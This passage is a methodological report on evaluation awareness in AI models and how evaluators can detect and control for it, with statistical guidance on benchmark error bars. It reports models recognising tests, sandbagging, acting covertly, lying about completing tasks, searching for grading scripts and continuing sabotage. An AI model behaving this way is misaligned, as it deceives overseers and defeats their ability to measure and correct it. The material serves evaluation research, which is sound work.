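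In sorting studies, researchers show a model a mixture of transcripts and ask which came from evaluations. One such study reported that models did better than chance and concluded that they can identify when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting other conversations is a different skill from recognising one's own situation. They note that an image classifier can separate indoor from outdoor photographs without being able to detect whether its own computer is indoors. Sorting still helps test designers, because a scenario that a model can't pick out from real transcripts probably contains few obvious clues that it is a test.

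A probe is usually a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations from prompts they have labelled as test or real use. It can detect that the model recognises a test even when the model's written reasoning doesn't mention it. However, the probe may instead be detecting something that often accompanies tests, such as tidy formatting. A team also needs at least grey-box access to the model to use a probe.

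Anthropic has developed a more elaborate version, the natural language autoencoder. One model translates activations into a short description, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. The description can still include invented details, so a statement such as "this appears to be a test" is a lead to check, not proof that the model suspected a test.

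### How often the signs appear

In early 2025, Apollo saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet spontaneously remark on testing in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. The clearest evidence of a rise comes from later that year, when Apollo and OpenAI compared an early and a late checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run, so differences between model families can't explain the result. Hobbhahn reports that stated awareness of testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. The late checkpoint also regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it.

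Evaluation awareness rose during a training run meant to improve the model's capabilities. In a separate part of the project, training against scheming at least doubled it in o3, even though the researchers had removed training examples that mentioned evaluation. Hobbhahn concluded that developers should expect the same from reinforcement learning in general. That is a reasonable inference from several models at two companies, though it doesn't predict how large the increase will be elsewhere. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen.

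None of these figures includes tests that a model recognised without writing so.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic measured unspoken awareness, and it is the source of the 6.5% figure that Apollo cited when arguing for deeper access. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the card, gives the full breakdown of turns in the conversations Anthropic examined. Some kind of awareness appeared in 7.6% of turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. If all the ambiguous turns were cases of awareness, the rate would be 17%, so the handling of ambiguous turns matters more here than the difference between spoken and unspoken awareness.

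The second document reports results from the autoencoder. Anthropic gave Claude coding work in which it might do something destructive, such as deleting important files. The autoencoder's descriptions contained signs of test awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned a test. They contained such signs on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, and in under 1% of real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

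That last figure matters because a detector that found awareness everywhere would be useless. But many conversations on claude.ai don't involve coding, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work. Real coding sessions would make a fairer comparison. Anthropic also built the detector, the model and the tests, and an outside team would need similar access to confirm the numbers.

### The GPT-5.5 sandbagging test

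Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows how test awareness can complicate even a very good result. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo gave the model questions and a reason to score below 50%. OpenAI's playbook explains the kind of reason Apollo used, which was that a high score might lead the model's developer to remove the ability or block its release.

GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of the questions correctly on the main task. On two other sets of questions it scored 100%, with or without the incentive. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did no sandbagging on any of these tasks. But in 52% of the main task's samples with the incentive, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% without the incentive. In some samples, the model specifically called the test a sandbagging or deception evaluation.

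The questions alone provoked suspicion 0% of the time, so the incentive caused it. Apollo needed the incentive to test for sandbagging, but the same text revealed that it was a test. Under these conditions, a model would answer correctly if it had no tendency to sandbag or if it had recognized the test.

Even if every wrong answer fell among the remaining 48% of samples, which had no clear written signs of awareness, GPT-5.5 was still right in about 99.2% of them. Stated awareness therefore can't explain all the good behaviour. Awareness that the model didn't write down could still explain it, and ruling that out would require examining the model's internals or using a less recognisable test.

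GPT-5.5 showed moderate or stronger awareness of an alignment test in 22.1% of all Apollo's samples, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3-Codex. Growing awareness evidently doesn't improve conduct on every test. When Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4.

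OpenAI interprets the sandbagging result as little behavioural evidence that the model deliberately underperformed, but still a reason for caution. That seems right. Apollo reported both the accuracy and the 52%. The accuracy alone would have reassured readers too much, and the 52% alone might have led them to assume that the model was hiding something.

### From awareness to a change in behaviour

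A model may recognise a test and do exactly what it would have done anyway. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that awareness, unless evaluators counter it, compromises the conclusions they draw. How badly depends on a second quantity, the difference that awareness makes to behaviour. If the test resembles real use in every other respect, the error in the measured rate of misbehaviour is:

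rate in use − rate in test = (share of tests recognised − share of real use mistaken for a test) × (misbehaviour when unaware − misbehaviour when aware)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model recognises half of all tests and mistakes 1% of real use for a test. It misbehaves 2% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 10% of the time when it doesn't. It would then misbehave in 6% of test runs but 9.9% of real use. If it misbehaved equally often in both states, the two rates would match even if it recognised every test. Measures of awareness show only how often the model thinks it is being tested, not how much that changes its behaviour.

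The second bracket requires an experiment that changes the model's awareness of being tested and measures the effect on its behavior. Apollo and OpenAI did this with o3 by editing its written reasoning. They counted covert actions, in which the model misrepresented or concealed something its users or developers would consider important. Apollo reports that covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being evaluated, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning into runs that had lacked it.

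The opposite edit moved the result in the opposite direction, which makes it less likely that cutting out part of the model's reasoning just disturbed its behaviour in other ways. The effect is substantial but incomplete, since o3 still acted covertly in almost a fifth of runs with the inserted reasoning. Hobbhahn said that Apollo didn't fully know why. One possibility he gave is that some of the underlying awareness remains after the visible words are removed, in which case the experiment understates the effect.

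*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, studied several reasoning models with public weights. The researchers trained probes to find activations linked to test awareness, then strengthened or weakened those activations and watched how the models handled harmful requests and stereotypes. Test awareness significantly affected the models' responses, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models. Some models may comply more readily with a harmful request if nothing real seems to be at stake.

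For such a model, the second bracket is negative and the test overstates the danger. An evaluator therefore can't subtract a fixed percentage from every good result, or assume that o3's reaction applies to the model being tested. The evaluator has to measure both brackets on that model, preferably on the same kind of task.

### When the signs become rarer

A fall in how often a model says it is being tested can mean that it recognises fewer tests or that its recognition is less visible to evaluators. Apollo made this point about GPT-5.6 Sol in a passage quoted by the news site Forkast. The article goes further and claims that the model has learned to keep its awareness internal, citing the finding that, at equal reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol reasons about its grading criteria more often than its predecessor did. That finding shows attention to grading, but by itself it isn't evidence of concealment.

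Forkast also reports a sandbagging test in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out the evaluation's purpose and got it wrong. A simple count would list those runs as "aware" without showing the direction in which the wrong guess shifted the answers. Evaluators should therefore record what purpose a model attributes to the test, as Orne did with his subjects, because behaviour depends on the purpose the subject perceives.

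METR wrote that if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, it could become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment, because the models might have learned to evade detection. One reason was how much it had seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. A developer could fairly object that both good and bad behaviour would then count against its model.

The complaint would be justified if test results were the only evidence, but METR also considers whether the developer avoids training against the model's written reasoning, since that training could teach the model to hide its intentions. It also considers whether the developer monitors its internal use closely enough to find incidents, and whether it shares them. If misbehaviour became rarer in monitored everyday work as well as in tests, and the developer had not trained against the written reasoning, real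 improvement would be the better explanation. A decline that appeared only in recognisable tests would be much less reassuring.

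## Designs that limit or expose the effect of being tested

An evaluator can make a test harder to recognise, or vary how much it looks like a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Before doing either, the evaluator can remove every transcript in which the model wrote that it might be in a test, then recalculate the result without any new runs. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) applies this check to a comparison between hints from a user and hints from a software tool. The filter removed 2.7% of the transcripts with a user's hint and 0.9% of those with a tool's hint, and the difference in results between the two groups barely shrank for any model.

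A large change would have pointed to awareness as a cause. A small change is weaker evidence that awareness was not a cause, because the filter misses awareness that the model didn't write down and may remove more of some kinds of task than others. The table lists further controls, roughly in the order a team would try them.

| Control | Access the team needs |
|---|---|
| Realistic settings and tasks from real use | Ordinary access to the model, and examples of real use |
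| Paired versions with and without a cue | Ordinary access |
| Neutral and benign controls | Ordinary access |
| Different stated consequences | Ordinary access, preferably with reasoning traces |
| Blind grading | Transcripts |
| Steering | The model's internals, or a steered version from the developer |
| Comparison after release | The developer's records of real use, or its cooperation |
| Further training, for capability tests | A way to train the model |

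### Making the test look like real use

Many behavioural tests use Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario for the model being tested, plays the user, and makes up the output of any software tools. These inventions can look fake, for example when a tool would make sabotage suspiciously easy.

The simplest remedy is to replace the invented parts with real ones. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. They showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and counted how often it picked the test as the real one. This "realism win rate" would be 50% if the judge were guessing. It rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in coding tests that gave the model a chance to cheat. However, judges rate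 a test transcript as more realistic when they see it second, according to *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile*, so a team should show every pair in both orders.

A model can also recognise a test from the task, even when the setting is realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of task and setting in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They recreated ordinary jobs from their institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a test environment modelled on it. The best model could tell the recreations from real use only 62% of the time. But when the same environment contained an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model they compared judged it more test-like than real use. Kissane and colleagues found that the task limited realism in the same way in a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown. Using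 real materials left the win rate near zero, rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it only to 19.3%.

Some suspicion may therefore be unavoidable. Souly and colleagues argue that it does little harm if the same task would make the model equally suspicious in real use, because the test then still represents real use. Kissane and colleagues provide some support for this, as they found that their judge often mistook real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests. But the argument requires suspicion to be about equally common in tests and in real use, which is hard to check for situations that seldom occur outside tests.

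In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used more computing power for each of the auditor's steps. The auditor drafts several versions of its next message or tool output, a copy of the tested model criticises them, and the auditor revises them. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use. This raised the realism win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. In coding tests, running the model inside its real harness also helped.

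The revisions also changed what the audits tested. With GPT-5.5, a 0-to-1 score for how closely the audits followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Blunt harmful requests became subtler and more gradual. Scores for concerning behaviour then fell for GPT-5.5 and rose for the other three models. A team can't attribute such a change to test awareness alone, because the requests also changed. The method also gives a copy of the tested model some influence over its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of collusion between the copies but didn't investigate the possibility.

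Making a test more realistic doesn't always uncover worse behaviour: Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. In *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs, often because they were overeager. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, making Gram's settings more realistic and removing nudges to misbehave brought the measured sabotage close to zero, so the test itself had caused some of the original misbehaviour. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes how Google DeepMind has also planted opportunities for sabotage in its real internal research code, which means an auditor has to invent less of the test setting.

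### Starting from real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used real conversations instead of invented scenarios. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They then asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of those simulated this way.

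By this measure, the simulated conversations looked no more like tests than real ones did. However, they cover what users commonly ask, so even a large sample may miss a rare but serious danger.

Agents are harder to simulate because the files and websites they used may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. When that model had aids, including the original conversation and a copy of the code from that time, a judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, up from 11.6% without them.

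Outside evaluators who can't see a developer's logs can run simulations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 63.9% of cases, such simulations correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would behave better. That is better than chance, but too unreliable to base a release decision on.

### Paired scenarios

Making scenarios more realistic weakens the cues that reveal a test, but it doesn't measure how those cues affect the model's behavior. To measure that effect, the team writes two versions of each scenario that differ in a single cue, runs both with the same settings and compares the results.

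Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) wrote 150 such pairs of harmful requests for *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, an earlier version of *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*. One pair asked for a forged academic record, either from Stanford University or from "Test University". QwQ complied with 36.2% of the requests that named real institutions and 69.7% of those that named fictional ones. Two other models also complied more often with the fictional versions. But forging a record from a university that doesn't exist is less harmful, so the lower stakes might explain the difference even if the models didn't suspect a test. A better cue, such as a folder called "billing_eval" instead of "billing", leaves the harm unchanged.

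Teams with an existing test can rewrite its prompts to look more like real use, then compare a model's answers to both versions. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* describes doing this with 371 role-playing prompts while preserving their meaning. Somebody should check the rewritten prompts, because a change in tone or difficulty could also change the answers.

Suppose a team writes 400 scenarios in which an agent could break a rule, such as a ban on opening other employees' files (the figures are invented). The agent attempts each scenario once with a folder name that suggests a test and once without it.

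| Invented results, in pairs | Violation without the cue | No violation without the cue | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violation with the cue | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| No violation with the cue | 23 | 365 | 388 |
| Total | 30 | 370 | 400 |

The agent breaks the rule in 3.0% of runs with the cue and 7.5% without it, a difference of 4.5 percentage points (95% interval about 1.9 to 7.1). The evidence for a difference comes from the 28 pairs in which only one version led to a violation. The violation occurred without the cue in 23 of these pairs and with it in 5. If the cue had no effect, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 1,000 tests (exact two-sided p of about 0.001).

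This is good evidence that the cue reduced violations in these scenarios. It doesn't show that the agent would break the rule 7.5% of the time in real use, because the version without the cue may still look like a test. Suppose the agent recognises a test in 90% of runs with the cue and 40% without it, and the cue affects behaviour only through this recognition. Because the cue raises recognition by 50 percentage points, the 4.5-point difference in violations implies a 9-point difference between aware and unaware runs. The agent would break the rule 2.1% of the time when aware and 11.1% when unaware. If it almost never suspected a test in real use, its violation rate would be about 11%.

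The team won't know the exact recognition rates, so 11% illustrates how misleading 7.5% could be but is not a corrected result. For the same reason, a lack of difference between the versions would be hard to interpret. If the agent recognised every scenario as a test with or without the folder name, removing the name would change nothing, however strongly awareness affected its behaviour.

### Neutral and benign controls

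Changing a folder name might affect the agent even if the new name has nothing to do with testing. The team can check this with a third version that uses a neutral name, such as "billing_north". If violations fall by the same amount in that version, the suggestion of a test isn't the reason.

A benign control keeps the setting but removes the reason or opportunity to misbehave. If the agent still refuses or acts strangely, something else in the setting is responsible. Souly and colleagues compared research on sensitive safety topics with routine work, such as improving a model's mathematics, and found refusals even in the routine work. Their auditor, which had instructions to look for misalignment, sometimes turned a harmless task into a questionable one, such as teaching a model to do pupils' homework for them. They had to remove those instructions to get a more neutral control.

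Tests that start a model partway through a scenario also need a control run from the ordinary starting point. UK AISI found no model that sabotaged research unprompted. When it gave models a transcript in which sabotage had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Without the result from the ordinary starting point, a reader might mistake the 7% for the rate at which Mythos Preview starts sabotage on its own.

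With enough runs, a team can vary several features of a scenario separately and estimate how each affects the odds that the model mentions a test. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports such estimates for the Claude 4.5 family, covering features such as a threat to the AI or human oversight of its actions. The estimates can show the team which parts of a scenario most need rewriting, but they cover only awareness that the model expresses in writing.

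### Changing the stated consequences

A model may behave differently if the text says its behaviour will affect what happens to it. In some of Souly and colleagues' scenarios, the research would change the tested model, and in others a different model. They found no confirmed sabotage in either case, so the comparison gave no sign that self-protection had influenced the results.

In a capability test, the same method can help detect sandbagging. The team gives the model the same questions under three conditions: with no stated consequence, with a promise that a high score will lead to wider release, and with a warning that developers will remove the ability if the score is high. Suppose the model scores 48%, 47% and 31%. The drop after the warning suggests sandbagging. If the score had also fallen to 31% after the promise, the extra text might simply have distracted the model.

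The warning can also reveal to the model that it is being tested, as Apollo's did with GPT-5.5. Making the warning less conspicuous has limited benefit, because a model can't respond to a consequence it doesn't notice. Equal scores under all three conditions are therefore weak evidence against sandbagging, especially if the reasoning traces mention a test.

### Hiding the version from graders

Graders who expect more violations without the cue may judge unclear transcripts to fit that expectation. To prevent this, someone outside the grading team removes the cue from the transcripts, replaces the transcripts' names with random numbers and mixes the two versions. The graders record every verdict before anyone reveals which version each transcript came from. Automated graders need the same precautions, because a file path or a line in their instructions can reveal the version.

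A blinded grader can still be inaccurate. An automated grader flagged some of Souly and colleagues' transcripts for sabotage, but every flagged case they reviewed by hand was a false alarm. If such errors are equally common in both versions, they mainly make a real difference harder to detect. If one version produces more of them, they can create an apparent difference where none exists, so people should check a sample from each.

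The model's reasoning may also reveal the version to a grader, for instance by discussing the folder name. In that case, one grader can judge the actions with the reasoning removed while another reads the reasoning for signs of test awareness. The first grader may misjudge cases where the model's intention matters, so the team should mark those cases as uncertain.

### Steering the model's awareness

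If the team has access to the model's internals, it can try to change the model's test awareness without changing the scenario. Steering does this by strengthening or weakening the internal pattern that a probe has linked to recognising a test. Abdelnabi and Salem steered three models with public weights by editing the weights that best matched the probe. On one set of prompts, QwQ's written signs of test awareness fell from 17.7% to 0.8% when they weakened the pattern, and rose to 57.9% when they strengthened it.

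The edits also changed how often the models carried out harmful requests that named real universities:

| Model | Unedited | Less test awareness | More test awareness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| QwQ | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

For Qwen3, an ordinary test would have understated how often the model complies when it is unaware of being tested. QwQ and Distill-Qwen changed in the opposite direction. But Qwen3 also complied slightly more often when its awareness was increased, which is odd if the edits changed only awareness. Editing a model may disturb other things, such as its general tendency to refuse. A team can check for this by making an equally large edit in an unrelated direction and testing whether the edited model still does ordinary tasks well.

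Developers have used steering on their own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing test awareness led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic also found some increase with Claude Mythos Preview. Outside evaluators can't repeat these experiments through an ordinary interface, so Apollo Research wants its parity rule to cover steerable versions of the model.

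### Comparing the test with behaviour after release

Comparing a test's forecast with real use makes the forecast much more informative. Before release, the team finalizes its grading method and records how often it expects each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the developer applies the same method to real conversations.

Williams and colleagues did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, fixing their forecasts before looking at the results from real use. They changed their method after the model's release but before seeing those results. Across several GPT-5 releases, they also compared their simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

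Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, so engineers may be able to fix it.

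This comparison comes too late to prevent harm from the model it examines, but it can show whether to trust the same test next time. It also has to cover more than a few days. Misbehaviour rates often varied more within a single release than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the models' instructions along the way.

### Recovering hidden ability

A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the model did its best. Evaluators can look for sandbagging by comparing the score with those of related models and earlier checkpoints. If a new checkpoint is better at ordinary programming but much worse at hacking, evaluators should find out why. Sandbagging is one explanation, but training may also have made the model refuse more often or weakened its hacking skill.

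Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well evaluators could detect deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tasks. A second team, which didn't know which two, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the models' activations. It classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three honest models, and the only model it was confident should be deployed was one of the two trained to underperform.

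Comparison with a reference model could also mislead the evaluators. A small model that they knew to be honest scored 97% at noughts and crosses, better than some much larger models, so an honest large model could look as if it were holding back. The evaluators put the chance of sandbagging on this game at 80% for one honest model and 90% for another.

Further training gave better results in a second phase, when the evaluators had 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct solutions. Taylor and colleagues found that a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, whereas demonstrations of other kinds of task did not. But this training also sometimes raised honest models' scores, and the evaluators ran out of time to try it on every task. They still classified only two of the five models correctly.

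A team can make a release decision without knowing why a score rose. Suppose the model had scored 25% on the invented hacking test, and training on a few solved tasks from the tuning set had raised its score to 55%. The model may have been sandbagging, or it may have needed an example of the expected format. Either way, a little training was enough to bring out the ability, so the team should compare 55% with the threshold and disclose the training. If the score had stayed at 25%, sandbagging would be less likely but still possible, because Taylor and colleagues worked with models that a team had trained to underperform, and further training may work less well on a model that sandbags without having been trained to.

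### Whether the controls create new problems

Making tests more realistic may only lead models to recognise subtler cues. If developers train models on realistic tests, or if descriptions of those tests enter the training data, later models may learn to spot the remaining differences between tests and real use. The low realism win rates for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are consistent with this, but they don't show that exposure to tests caused them.

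Developers can reduce the risk by keeping information about evaluations out of training, one of the measures discussed in *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*. Tests that start from real conversations also give models fewer cues to learn. A model that treated those conversations as tests would probably suspect many real users too, and any extra caution would carry over into real use. This approach is convincing for everyday misbehaviour but less so for rare and extreme situations, because evaluators have few real examples to build on.

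Steering a model to suppress test awareness may create a state that never occurs in real use. Models in real use usually lack that awareness because nothing suggests a test. A steered model still receives the clues, but the steering interferes with its usual response to them. Any misbehaviour might come from that conflict.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the steered rate as a forecast, but steering can still test whether good behaviour depends on the model recognising the test. If misbehaviour rises under steering, the team can look for the same effect in paired scenarios, which change only the text the model reads. A rise in both would be hard to dismiss as a side effect of steering. If the rise appears only under steering, the team should report it as a warning sign but not use it to estimate how often users will encounter the behaviour.

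## Redoing the statistics: what the numbers can support

To check the invented hacking test, a second analyst needs a file with one row for each of the 600 attempts, giving the task, the outcome and any fault the audit found. The analyst can reproduce the headline score of 57.0% from that file in a minute, but will need longer to estimate how far chance could have moved the score, and the estimate depends on which tasks the score is meant to describe.

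### These tasks, or tasks like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of tasks in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar tasks that could have been in the test.

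Suppose a model always solves the same 68 of a benchmark's 120 tasks and never solves the other 52. Rerunning the test would give the same score, so its benchmark accuracy is certain. But on a fresh set of 120 similar tasks, it might solve 60 or 75. An interval for generalized accuracy is therefore wider than one for benchmark accuracy, because it has to account for which tasks were chosen as well as variation between attempts. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

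The claim in the invented plan is about "multi-step security tasks of this kind", so the analyst needs generalized accuracy. The 120 tasks weren't drawn at random from a real population, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats tasks as a random draw from a larger, hypothetical one in order to study the skill behind the score. The interval then accounts for the chance involved in drawing these tasks rather than others from the same source, but not for bias in the source. If the team wrote mostly attacks on websites, the analyst can't use a formula to extend the result to attacks on power stations.

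### Two standard errors

A standard error is the typical distance between a score and its long-run value that chance alone would produce. For a large sample, the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The simplest formula treats every attempt as independent:

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ N]

Here p is the score and N is the number of attempts. With p = 0.57 and N = 600, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points and the interval runs from 53.0% to 61.0%.

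The second formula starts by averaging the five attempts at each task, which leaves 120 numbers:

standard error = s ÷ √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the task averages and n is the number of tasks. If s is 0.40 (an invented figure, like the others in this example), the standard error is 3.7 points and the interval runs from 49.8% to 64.2%.

The second interval is the right one for drawing conclusions about similar tasks. A model that has solved a task four times will probably solve it a fifth time, so the fifth attempt adds little information about other tasks. For this reason, Miller warns against pooling all the answers. In the example, 600 attempts provide about as much information as 180 independent ones would.

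The pooled formula also doesn't suit benchmark accuracy, which is the accuracy on these exact 120 tasks. Only the variation between attempts at the same task matters for that, and in the example it gives a margin of about 2.6 points, or an interval of 54.4% to 59.6%. The pooled interval is wider than this, but still too narrow for the question the team asked.

Tasks can also resemble each other. If ten tasks involve attacking the same program, a model that knows the program may solve all ten. The analyst should treat the ten as a group, or cluster, and calculate a clustered standard error, which grows with the correlation inside the groups. Miller calculated it for real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. Understated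 standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small.

### Applying the decision rule

The audit produced several scores, and each needs its own interval.

| Score (all figures invented) | Tasks | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
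| Headline, attempts treated as independent | 120 | 57.0% | 53.0–61.0% |
| Headline, from task averages | 120 | 57.0% | 49.8–64.2% |
| Solvable tasks only, refusals and shortcuts counted as failures | 114 | 53.7% | 46.3–61.0% |
| Main result under the plan | 120 | 51.0% | about 44–58% |
| Second score, unrepeatable attempts counted as successes | 120 | 66.0% | about 59–73% |

The upper end of the interval is above 50% in every row, so under the plan's rule the threshold counts as reached and the developer has to add safeguards. But the corrected score of 53.7% doesn't show that the model crossed the threshold, because its interval extends down to 46.3%. An analyst who pooled the attempts and skipped the audit would have reported an interval entirely above 50% and claimed that the crossing was proven.

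A defensible statement would be: "On the solvable tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, 53.7% of attempts succeeded. The 95% interval for similar tasks is 46.3% to 61.0%. The model's success rate could therefore be above or below 50%, and safeguards are required because the result doesn't rule out a rate above 50%." Beside this statement, the report should give the 51.0% from the plan's main analysis, which the team chose before seeing any data.

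The last two rows differ by 15 points, about the width of either interval, so chance accounts for only about half of the uncertainty. The rest comes from the 90 attempts the team couldn't repeat, and a standard error doesn't include it.

The analyst can also calculate how often the rule gives the wrong result. With a standard error of 3.7 points, the rule requires safeguards unless the model scores below about 43%. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score that low in about 2.5% of tests. The rule would require safeguards in about 87% of tests for a model with a true rate of 47%, and in more than a fifth of tests for a model with a true rate of 40%.

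### More tasks or more attempts

Each task average varies for two reasons, which the analyst can separate:

standard error = √[(variance between tasks + variance within tasks ÷ attempts per task) ÷ number of tasks]

In the example, the variance between tasks is about 0.138 and the variance within tasks is about 0.108. More attempts per task reduce only the error from within-task variance, as the margins for different designs show.

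| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Margin (invented figures) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 120 | 1 | 120 | ±8.9 points |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | ±7.2 points |
| 120 | 10 | 1,200 | ±6.9 points |
| 240 | 5 | 1,200 | ±5.1 points |

Doubling the attempts at each task would use as much computing as doubling the number of tasks, but would gain almost nothing. Specialists need time to write new tasks, though, so a team may still settle for more attempts.

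Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. Miller advises against lowering it as a shortcut to reduce uncertainty, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the lower setting. Lowering it changes the system being tested and can increase the uncertainty. In his example of a true-or-false test, removing the randomness makes the model either always right or always wrong on each question, which triples the smallest variance the evaluator could otherwise have reached.

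Repeated attempts are still worth having, because an average hides how consistent a model is. One model might solve the same 72 of 120 tasks every time, while another solves each task in three attempts out of five. Both score 60%, but a company could keep the first one away from the tasks it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with a number between 0 and 1:

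outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2 × success rate on the task − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every attempt ends the same way and 0.04 if three attempts in five succeed, so the first model scores 1 and the second 0.04. With only five attempts per task, these scores are slightly too high, since a model that succeeded by coin toss would score 0.2 on average. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly.

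For hacking, the chance of at least one success in several attempts may matter more than the average, because an attacker can try again. The model's chance of success averages 57% but differs widely between tasks. If those chances follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with the same average and spread, the model would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 78% of tasks. If its chance were 57% on every task, that figure would be 98.5%.

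Predicting the result of 80 attempts from five is harder. A model that fails a task five times may be unable to do it, or may succeed in one attempt in ten, in which case at least one of 80 attempts would almost certainly succeed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of beta distributions to the results of all the tasks together. On real benchmark data, its estimates from five attempts per task closely followed those from 80. An evaluator who relies on the method for a new kind of task should still run 80 attempts on at least a few of those tasks.

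### Generalized linear mixed models

AI 800-3 also recommends the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which other sciences have long used. In a GLMM, each result depends on the AI model's ability and the task's difficulty. The analyst builds a GLMM in five steps.

1. Keep every attempt as a separate success or failure, labelled with its task and the AI model.
2. Convert the chance of success into log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Even odds become 0, and very likely successes become large positive numbers.
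3. Write the log-odds as the AI model's ability plus an adjustment for the task, positive for easy tasks and negative for hard ones.
4. Assume that the task adjustments follow a bell curve around zero, and let the software find the abilities and the width of the curve that best explain the results.
5. Average the predicted chance of success over the whole curve to estimate accuracy on similar tasks.

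The last step matters because a model's success rate on a typical task differs from its average over all tasks. A model with log-odds of success of 0.5 on a typical task has about a 62% chance of succeeding at it. If difficulty varies widely, with a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds, the model's average success rate over all tasks is only about 56%.

Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). For generalized accuracy, GLMMs gave about the same scores as plain averages but often narrower intervals. The intervals may narrow less when an evaluator tests only one model, because there are fewer results from which to estimate each task's difficulty.

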